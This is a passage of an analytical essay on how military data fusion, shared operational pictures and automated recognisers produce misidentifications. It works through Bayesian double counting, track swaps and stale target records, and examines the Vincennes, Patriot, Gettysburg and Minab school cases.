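Suppose the second report in the worked case came from someone who had simply read the first. It adds no evidence, so the correct figure is still 40 percent, but software that treats it as new evidence will show 80 percent. A third report copied the same way would raise the figure to 96 percent. This error is called double counting, or data incest among engineers. Stone Soup's tutorial *Avoiding Data Incest* models a network in which one sensor's data reach the fusion node by two routes, which makes the node overconfident.

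Repeated reports of the same detection are often hard to recognise. A drone unit might send a detection to a brigade headquarters and also to an intelligence cell, which writes a report about "an enemy vehicle near the bridge". The brigade then receives an image and a written report an hour apart, from two different organisations, and the wording may not show that both came from one camera.

For dependent reports, Bayes' rule needs a different ratio for the second one:

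probability of the second report, given the first, if hostile ÷ probability of the second report, given the first, if not hostile

For an exact copy, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Many reports are only partly dependent. Two analysts may look at the same blurred image, or two recognisers may have learned from the same training pictures and make the same mistakes. If the second report agrees with the first in 80 percent of hostile cases and 40 percent of the others, the ratio is 2 and the odds double to 12 to 9, a probability of 57 percent.

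One remedy is to attach the original source and time to each report so that software can discard repeats. This works only if every system along the way preserves those details. Masinsin found that operators of specialised identification equipment still passed their results by voice to other operators, who then typed them into the network. These typed entries may no longer be linked to the original sensor.

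Another remedy is to share the evidence instead of the conclusion. Stevens, in *Single Integrated Air Picture*, names Link 16 as the main military radio data network that US forces use to build the air picture. Bodenmüller points out that a unit receiving a final identification over such a link cannot see the evidence behind it. Like Stroscher and Schneider, he prefers to send the likelihoods from each source before anyone has interpreted them as friendly or hostile. The receiving unit can then recognise a source it has already used, if the message identifies the source.

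If two headquarters know which evidence they share, software can divide it out when combining their estimates, so that it counts only once. Suppose both have the receiver's report, with a likelihood ratio of 6, and the second also has an independent report with a ratio of 3. The first then has a total ratio of 6 and the second has 18. Multiplying these totals gives 108, which counts the receiver's report twice and, with starting odds of 1 to 9, produces a probability of 92 percent. Dividing by the shared 6 gives 18 and the correct probability of 67 percent.

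When engineers don't know how much the sources overlap, they can use covariance intersection, a cautious method that takes a weighted mix of two estimates without assuming they are independent. If two position estimates each have a standard error of 10 metres, ordinary fusion gives an error of about 7 metres, whereas covariance intersection keeps it at 10. Clark and Campbell's *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters* adapts the method for tracking many objects in networks where information can travel in loops.

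Software can treat identity in a similar way. In the worked case, it would take the square root of each ratio before multiplying. Since √6 × √6 is 6, the probability would stay at 40 percent. That is right if the second report is a copy of the first, but far too low if it is independent, in which case the probability should rise to 80 percent. *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, by Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, describes the general dilemma that keeping the records needed for the best possible fusion can be too difficult, while the cautious methods throw away too much information.

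### Choosing a category

The result so far is a set of probabilities, but operators expect a category. The SIAP Task Force lists seven categories from a US standard for map symbols: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. A pending track has not yet been through identification, while an unknown track has been through it without a clear result. On most US and NATO displays, friendly tracks are blue, hostile tracks red, neutral tracks green and unknown tracks yellow.

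Bodenmüller's software recommends the category with the lowest expected loss, which is not always the most probable category. A loss table sets out how bad it would be to choose each category if it turned out to be wrong. For each category, the software multiplies each loss by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. The table below uses invented losses for the contact in the worked case.

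| Category | Loss if hostile | Loss if not hostile | Total at 40% | Total at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Suspect | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Hostile | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The software recommends "unknown" at 40 percent and "hostile" at 80 percent. If the second report was a copy of the first, double counting has changed the symbol from yellow to red.

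The losses also depend on the situation. Bodenmüller gives the example of software that switches to a different table when the alert state changes from peace to tension. If commanders then judge a missed attacker to be five times as serious, all the figures in the "loss if hostile" column rise fivefold. At a 40 percent probability of being hostile, "hostile" now has the lowest total, at 6.0, followed by "suspect" at 6.4. The contact turns red although it is still more likely than not to be harmless. That can be reasonable for a crew deciding whether to raise its guard, but a pilot who sees the symbol may think the identification is nearly certain.

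None of the seven categories means "civilian". Bodenmüller's underlying classes distinguish civil from military within each side, so an enemy country's merchant ship has a separate class. His software can work out a ship's side from AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity to avoid collisions. Part of the ship's AIS identity number gives its country of registration, and the software looks up that country's allegiance. A trawler registered in an enemy country would therefore count as an enemy object. The software separately assesses whether a ship is civil or military, but anyone who sees only the colour will miss this. AIS messages are easy to fake, so the software checks them against other records and alerts the operator to discrepancies.

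### Merged, duplicated and swapped tracks

Fairbairn lists "duals", "swaps" and "merges" as possible causes of friendly fire, and crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft after misidentifying them.

In a merge, two objects share one track. Radar may show two fighters flying close together as a single contact. When they separate, the software has to start a second track and determine which aircraft keeps the old number and identity. The same problem can occur when a bus overtakes a military truck on a narrow road. While they are side by side, the shared picture may show only one symbol, so a commander can't tell from it that the bus is there.

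A dual occurs when one object has two tracks, often because of the alignment errors described above. The SIAP Task Force measures duplication by dividing the number of tracks by the number of tracked objects, so 13 tracks on 10 aircraft give 1.3, and a perfect picture gives 1. Duals make the enemy look stronger than it is. One aircraft can also be labelled friendly on one track and hostile on the other, and an operator who deletes the wrong track leaves the false identity on the screen. Masinsin reports that operators and observers noted many duplicate tracks in a 1999 US combat identification exercise. The exact numbers are classified, but Masinsin rated the problem a significant handicap to the mission.

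In a swap, two tracks exchange objects, usually after passing close to each other. In the same exercise, swaps left "friend" tracks associated with hostile groups. Farrell describes an adversary and a civilian whose paths cross. Once they separate, nobody can tell which is which, so Farrell argues that the software should assign both possibilities to both tracks. If a later report establishes that one is civilian, the software can deduce that the other is the adversary.

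This deduction saves time, but it is only as reliable as the labels from before the crossing. Suppose the "adversary" label had an 80 percent chance of being right and the "civilian" label was certain. After the crossing, each track is equally likely to be either object, and a reliable report then identifies one as civilian. The report may have found the known civilian, which has a weight of 0.5, or a supposed adversary who was really a civilian, which has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The other track is hostile only if the report found the known civilian and the "adversary" label was right, which has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The probability that the other track is hostile is therefore 0.4 out of 0.6, or 67 percent. Farrell's "must be" would turn a doubtful label into a certain one, and a third vehicle joining the road would weaken the deduction further.

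### Old labels that persist

Tracks often break when an object passes behind a hill, under a bridge or below a radar's coverage. In the 1999 exercise, some identified aircraft went back to "unknown" after such gaps. Losing a "friend" label this way can be dangerous, so engineers have good reason to reconnect the new track to the old one.

Farrell calls this track stitching. The software checks whether the object could have travelled from the end of the old track to the start of the new one in the time available, and then whether the evidence about identity is consistent. If both checks pass, the software attaches the old track's history to the new one, including where the object came from and the analysts' assessment of intent. If the armed group's pickup had driven into a tunnel and the farmer's pickup had come out at the other end, the software could have attached the armed group's history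 to the farmer's pickup. Matching "pickup truck" labels from the recogniser would have supported the error, even though thousands of vehicles fit that description.

A new detection of the matching type may also make an old label look current. The track's position is a few seconds old, but the report behind its hostile label may date from the day before. Records of fixed sites can remain in use for much longer, as the outdated file in accounts of the Minab school strike suggests. It would help to show the age of the identity evidence separately from the age of the position, since the two can differ by hours or years.

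### The loss of uncertainty on the display

A fused estimate might be 55 percent hostile, 35 percent neutral and 10 percent friendly. It appears on the screen as a red symbol, as does an estimate that is 99 percent hostile. Many displays show "suspect" and "hostile" in the same red and distinguish them only by the outline. The SIAP Task Force's sample scoring rules count either label as correct for a hostile aircraft.

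Links between systems can remove more detail. At the time of Masinsin's study, Link 16 had eight identity categories, while the older Link 11 had only pending, unknown, friend and hostile. A "suspect" track passed from Link 16 to Link 11 could arrive as "hostile" or "unknown", or not appear on the receiving screen. If it arrived as "hostile", the receiving headquarters would see a firm identification that nobody had made. These networks have changed since 2000, but any translation into a shorter list of categories forces a choice among the same outcomes.

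An empty area of the screen can also be misleading. The Marine Corps air operations centre that Masinsin describes could hold only 250 tracks and discarded the rest. About 90 percent of air traffic in busy coastal regions was commercial, so many of the aircraft missing from the screen would have been civilian.

Farrell suggests reporting an identity only as precisely as the evidence allows. A display could show "surface vessel" until there was enough evidence for "destroyer". Percentages or a list of sources would also show some of the uncertainty, but an officer with hundreds of symbols on the screen cannot read a list for each. The system could show this detail only for tracks that someone has nominated as targets, where a mistake does the most harm.

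### How several headquarters come to share one error

The SIAP Task Force calls a picture common when every participant has the same number, position and identity for each track. It scores this "commonality" separately from whether the identities are correct, so a track counts as fully common even if ten headquarters all show the same airliner as hostile.

Suppose three headquarters each identify a contact from independent evidence, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. All three will be wrong in one case in a thousand. If they instead share one picture with the same error rate, all three will be wrong in one case in ten. The average number of mistaken headquarters is 0.3 either way. But with separate pictures, when one headquarters was wrong, at least one other would nearly always disagree, which would give them a reason to check.

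Officers who share a display can also mistake a second view of the same track for independent confirmation. Suppose a brigade asks division whether it sees the hostile contact near the bridge, and division says yes because it is looking at the brigade's own track. Division would give the same answer whether or not the contact was hostile, so under Bayes' rule the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence. If someone then enters "confirmed by division" in the track record, a misclassification will appear to have a second source.

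The Task Force also measures identification completeness, the share of tracked objects that have any identity at all. This measure can encourage hasty labels if commanders look at it alone. If 80 of 100 objects have an identity and an operator marks the other 20 hostile without evidence, completeness rises from 80 to 100 percent. The Task Force therefore measures correctness separately, but outside a test the true identities may be unknown.

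Separate pictures also have drawbacks. Masinsin shows one track that an air defence unit had labelled hostile while an AWACS radar plane had it as unknown. With such a difference, one unit could fire at something another was still checking. A common picture also lets a correction reach everyone at once, if the network works. One US warship in Masinsin's data exchanged messages with the rest of the force successfully about 80 percent of the time at best and less than 15 percent at worst. A ship with such a poor connection could go on showing a hostile symbol long after everyone else had removed it.

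### How fusion and context correct errors

Fusion can remove false labels as well as create them. Suppose the contact at 80 percent hostile then sends a valid friendly transponder code, and non-hostile contacts are 20 times as likely as hostile ones to send such a code. The odds that the contact is hostile fall from 4:1 to 4:20, a probability of 17 percent. A commander with only the receiver and the camera would still have wrongly thought the contact was probably hostile. Peri (2001) describes a demonstration in which software matched simulated reports of electronic emissions to existing radar tracks and used them to classify and identify the tracks. Radar alone often gives little more than position and speed, so other kinds of evidence add a great deal.

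Bodenmüller's software also compares each pair of sources and warns the operator if one makes an identity very likely and the other makes it very unlikely. It runs a similar check against the expected mix of forces. These warnings can expose a mismatched report or a faulty sensor, but the first check will not catch copies of one report being counted twice, because the copies agree.

Context can correct a weak reading, much as a second sensor can. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, Banerjee and Moore, 2018) gives the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80 percent confidence. An operator might raise that to 90 percent over Kyiv and cut it to 0.01 percent over New York. The paper's software calculates such adjustments. It learns how often each type of object appears in a given setting and which types appear together, and combines this with the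 sensor's reading and uncertainty.

In an invented missile-defence case, the sensor could not distinguish between three possible types for one warhead, so each type had a probability of about 33 percent. The sensor had already identified a second warhead nearby. The probability of one candidate type rose to 67 percent if the launching country often fired it alongside the second warhead's type, and fell to 16 percent if the country rarely used it. When the country was unknown, the software estimated it from the other warheads in the image. In one such case, the probability rose only from 33 to 37 percent, which was appropriate for such weak evidence.

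George and colleagues call the improvement dramatic, but they assumed the sensor readings in these examples and did not measure how often the corrected answer was right. The result also varied with the method of calculation, from 67 to 75 percent for the same warhead. The wrong context can make the result worse. In a test based on ordinary photographs, the software had to decide whether a blurred object beside a dog was another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. It gave skis a score of 0.65 percent when it treated the picture as an animal photograph and 64 percent when it treated the picture as a sports photograph.

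A military version might use "combat zone" as its context, which would raise the estimated probability that an unclear vehicle is hostile. This is sound if the zone contains many enemy vehicles. But if planners drew the zone because of earlier detections by the same recogniser, the recogniser's false labels would count twice, first as detections and again as context. George and colleagues' model is also designed to leave very high-confidence sensor readings almost unchanged, so it would do little to correct the recogniser's high-confidence errors.

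## Aircraft shot down after automated or shared misidentification

Air defence has the best public record of misidentifications that led to a shot, because ships and aircraft record much of their data and governments usually investigate when a crew destroys the wrong aircraft. Much of the evidence concerns identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies automatically. IFF has several modes, including Mode II for military aircraft and Mode III for both military aircraft and airliners. A valid military reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply may mean only that the equipment has failed.

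### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system connected a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. It also recorded data, which investigators could compare with what the crew said. The table uses the timeline from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

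| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The crew is already tracking the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | A crew member reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer suggests a possible airliner |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Crew members report falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
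| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

The radar and the transponder both showed a steady climb. The aircraft was inside a civilian air corridor at about 380 knots and answered only in Mode III, with the code the airport had assigned. The radar operators could not judge the aircraft's size, so an Airbus and a fighter looked alike to them.

The airliner was labeled an F-14 because of an IFF reply that probably came from another aircraft. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console, his IFF equipment began sending interrogation signals to an area around Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. This area did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. He then saw a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have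 sent it, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The main Aegis computer never attached the Mode II code to the airliner. The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague added the F-14 tag to the airliner's symbol on the large display. A person made the same kind of matching error that occurs in data fusion. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

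The crew had other evidence, but much of it was ambiguous. The supervisor checked a schedule of commercial flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. It was about three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor, and the captain, Will Rogers, considered that position unusual for an airliner. The pilot did not answer radio warnings, probably because he was busy talking to air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend.

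Recent experience may also have misled the crew. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. The challenges were a poor guide to how common airliners were because crews had mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious.

On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members judged the contact to be a pilgrim flight. They said they told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember it. Their captain, David Carlson, also decided, correctly, that the aircraft was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture and did not send his assessment. His trust in Vincennes's equipment therefore deprived its crew of an independent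 check.

### The reassigned track number and the reports of descent

In the last minute before the launch, several crew members believed the aircraft was descending towards them and speeding up. The large display did not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a smaller screen or ask somebody. Rogers relied on his air defence adviser, who had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it because he trusted the people making the reports.

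A change of track number may explain part of the mistake. Vincennes had first reported the airliner on the data link as track 4474, while Sides had it as 4131. The software then assigned 4131 to the airliner and 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

The official timeline provides some support for this. At about 06:52, an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, which then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. After the shootdown, the crew reported that their target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner's recorded speed before the missile hit was at most about 385 knots.

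The U.S. Department of Defense found that no "track crossover" had occurred on the link, because no two aircraft had shared track number 4131. Someone could still have asked about a track number that had been reassigned. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, examines how much transposed track numbers could have contributed to the shootdown.

The mix-up explains less well the repeated reports that the aircraft was descending. Most of them came from one petty officer, who later recalled that the number had changed. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously misread the data to fit it, which they called "scenario fulfilment". He may also have called out the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude. Some testimony was certainly unreliable. One man remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its altitude as it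 fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the contact. The regional task force commander had agreed that he could fire if he warned the aircraft first, but the commander had no live data link to check the F-14 report. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

The inquiry found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had been told. It also concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Senior officers disagreed about which error mattered most. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the descent report or the F-14 label had changed the outcome, because without them the aircraft would still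 have been "assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the crew's initial default label did more harm than the later mistakes, because only positive evidence of a civilian flight would have removed it.

### The British Tornado and the Patriot battery

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the Army developed to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to intercept missiles as well.

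The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's radar tracked the jet at just under 18,000 feet, as it began descending towards its base, and received no IFF reply. The Board of Inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could interrogate aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would not have helped if a power failure had disabled every mode.

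Patriot's computer labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. It used fixed rules about an object's flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and limited to the known threat from Iraq. This is one of the clearest cases where the recogniser itself was wrong, although it used written rules rather than a neural network.

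The Patriot crew had little other evidence to go on because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Tornado pilot was following the published speed and height procedures, but these did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

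The battery crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The Board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification rules, the rules of engagement, crew training and the Tornado's IFF. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder failure and found that the crew had followed procedures. Both accounts can be true, but a more reliable transponder would not fix the broad classification rules under which its failure led to a missile warning.

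Such rules were more dangerous because aircraft sorties far outnumbered missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board review, which counted 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war but only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 4,000, the software would have shown about ten false missiles, more than the number of real attacks. Many sorties never came near a battery, but the example shows how rare mistakes could outnumber correct warnings.

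Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the same war, killing its pilot. The system identified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, quoted by Brookings, found that the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Just before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Citing the Navy's investigation, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

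The cruiser's sensors gave an incomplete picture. The crew reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the ship fired, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. The Link 16 data network had failed for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF sometimes displayed old data or failed to match its replies to tracks from other sensors.

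The jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew came to believe they were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Failures of IFF and the data network made the false identity easier to accept, but neither published account states whether software or a person proposed the missile label.

The people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, so they did not know that a missing reply was weaker evidence of a missile than usual. Suppose working equipment displays a reply from 98 percent of friendly jets and from no missiles. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, it is only about twice as likely. A crew that still treats a missing reply as strong evidence of a missile will be badly overconfident.

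Other evidence pointed to returning aircraft, because the carrier had launched them and was recovering them, but the cruiser's crew thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Gettysburg had not helped plan the strike and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The group's leaders had also reassigned some of the returning jets to air defence after the Houthis responded faster than expected, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

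At 23:25, as the firing began, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly "blue tracks" where the group had been showing a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Correct information had reached the shared picture, but the ceasefire order came too late. Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch did not give it for almost five minutes.

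The captain of Gettysburg decided to fire. The investigators quoted by The War Zone acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited what he knew, but they still judged his decision wrong on the information he had and "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy removed him from command the following month. The verdict was much harsher than the one Rogers received, although both captains relied on crews that had misidentified an aircraft during combat.

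The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It leaves out the equipment faults, which could lead readers to think the problem was mainly discipline. But one Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects since the incident.

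### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters in Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The statement did not specify the weapon or explain how the mistake occurred.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible for the shootdowns. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* notes that neither government had confirmed this. In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with pilots who said their own raid had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly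 fire shootdowns*). The pilots had an obvious interest in claiming credit.

None of these accounts establishes what the Kuwaitis' sensors or displays showed. There is good evidence that the case was friendly fire, but not that it resulted from an error by an automated recogniser or in a shared operational picture.

### Operator control in Patriot and Aegis

Patriot's computer classified the object and recommended an attack, which the crew could approve or stop. On Vincennes, by contrast, Aegis supplied positions, altitudes and transponder codes, and people decided what the aircraft was.

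The Patriot crew trusted a computer that had misidentified the Tornado, while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data about the airliner in theirs. Telling operators to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped on Vincennes, where the computer had the right altitude and had never attached the military code to the airliner. On Gettysburg, the computer's inputs were unreliable and the crew needed to know which ones had failed, so telling them to trust it more or less would not have been enough.

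The US Army later restricted Patriot's automatic mode. Brookings reports that operators may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. They can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but normally use automatic.

The computer's label determines which mode applies, so this rule protects an aircraft only if the system has recognised it as one. In 2003 the system labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. If it made the same mistakes today, both jets would fall into the categories where automatic fire is normal.

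Manual mode may not help much if the operator only confirms the computer's recommendation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's study of the 2003 shootdowns, argued that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

### Fixed rules and learned recognisers

Patriot's classifier used rules written by engineers, so the Board could say which rules the Tornado had met and why they were too broad. A neural network has no such rules to inspect. Investigators would need the original sensor data, the exact model version and information about its training images, and even then they might not find one clear reason for the label. A network's errors are also harder to correct, because retraining it to fix one error may change how it classifies other objects, whereas engineers can narrow a written rule and predict most of the effects.

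*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) argues that learned systems also spread errors further, because every unit running the same model repeats them, whereas the 2003 failure was confined to one battery. The paper is right about shared models but overstates the contrast, because software with rules written by engineers can also repeat a mistake wherever it is used. The Board blamed generic criteria in Patriot's software, which other batteries presumably used too, and the IFF software fault in the Gettysburg case affected many ships.

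Patriot's preparation did not match the actual war. Its rules reflected missiles from around the world, and its crews expected heavy missile attacks, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Learned recognisers are similarly unprepared when the terrain changes or an object fits none of their classes, and their confidence percentages can hide this.

Recognisers that look for ground targets also lack the transponder replies that air defence crews could use as evidence. Airliners and friendly military aircraft usually carry transponders, but a bus or a farmer's truck has nothing comparable, so the lack of a reply does not help to distinguish it from an enemy vehicle.

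Crews often have more time to decide when the target is on the ground. Rogers had less than four minutes and the Patriot crew about one, and both believed they were under attack. A drone watching a parked vehicle usually faces no such danger. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 naval study, recommends waiting or moving the drone closer for a better view, even at the risk of losing the drone.

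## The Minab school strike and the outdated target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US intelligence had kept a record of the site for years, and it still described the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The planners who put the school on a target list were targeting a building, and they had far more time than the crews of Vincennes or the Patriot battery.

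Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described a Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. The fullest accounts are two Bloomberg stories, which the Los Angeles Times ran in June and September as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials said they could share only part of what they knew, and outsiders cannot check their account against the investigation.

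### A military building that became a school

*Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) traces the building's history in satellite images. In 2013 the building stood inside the wall of a compound that belongs to a coastal missile brigade of the IRGC navy. A representative of Iranian teachers' associations told Amnesty that it had once been the compound's command headquarters. Amnesty could not determine when it became a school, but the images show the site changing in stages. The table combines the images with Bloomberg's account.

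| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | The building is inside the compound, which has guard posts along its wall |
| October 2016 | New walls separate it from the compound, and it has three gated entrances of its own |
| 2017–2018 | Bright paint, play markings and a football pitch appear |
| 2019 | A US analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the main target database |
| After 2019 | Analysts review the building several more times, but nobody updates the database |
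| 2023–2025 | Images from school days show people outside the entrances |
| Early 2026 | The record goes into Maven, and the site emerges as a recommended first-day target |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school |

Anyone could have found the school online. It had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that even a scan of Iranian business listings revealed the school.

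The wording of the analyst's 2019 remark is not public, though news reports often call it a warning. Bloomberg's sources said only that the analyst remarked on changes at the site. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. If the written remark mentioned only new walls, a colleague who found it might still have taken the building for a military one.

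According to the New York Times, targeting staff were using images that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date them to about 2019. The walls, separate entrances and painted playground were already there by then, so the age of the imagery explains less than it seems to. Either the images were somewhat older, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised what they meant. The second explanation is plausible because Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared newer pictures with older ones.

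The evidence points to a strike aimed at the school building rather than a miss. The school stood about 74 metres from the nearest structure hit in the compound, and officials told Bloomberg that the school site was on the list of proposed targets. The target record had accurate coordinates but an outdated description of the site.

### MIDB and its delayed replacement

The record was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence body, is responsible for the database. Under US targeting doctrine, MIDB is still the authoritative source on foreign military sites, according to the June Los Angeles Times article.

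MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, so one outdated entry can both mark a building as a possible target and leave it off the no-strike list. While the database described the Minab building as an IRGC facility, planners had a reason to nominate it as a target and no school entry that would have stopped them.

Analysts can write remarks about satellite images in at least two other systems, neither of which has historically been connected to MIDB. For the 2019 remark to change the target record, somebody had to notice it, judge that it mattered and enter the correction by hand. At Minab, two pieces of information about the same building were not linked, whereas errors in data fusion often come from joining reports that describe different objects.

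Old records were a familiar problem. In the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct it. From 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies set out to update several thousand targets there. Updating the most important ones took more than a year, even with satellites assigned to collect new images.

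There is no public figure for how many records are wrong, but errors build up when a list is not updated. If, for example, half a percent of the military buildings on a list of 1,000 change to civilian use each year, the list will have about five wrong entries after one year without an update and about 34 after seven.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. MIDB's planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the work. As of 2026, both systems are in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule and authoritative target data still come from MIDB. A non-public edition of the doctrine, revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg, states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged"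 for targeting and tells staff not to rely on local databases.

The DIA did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about MIDB, MARS or the school. A spokesperson said its analysts draw on all sources, including imagery, intercepted signals and human informants. CNN reported in March that CENTCOM had used outdated DIA intelligence to create the coordinates for the Minab strike, though the spokesperson's description may be true of the agency's work in general.

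### The first-day target list

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC navy, which defends the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, was high on CENTCOM's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day of the attack.

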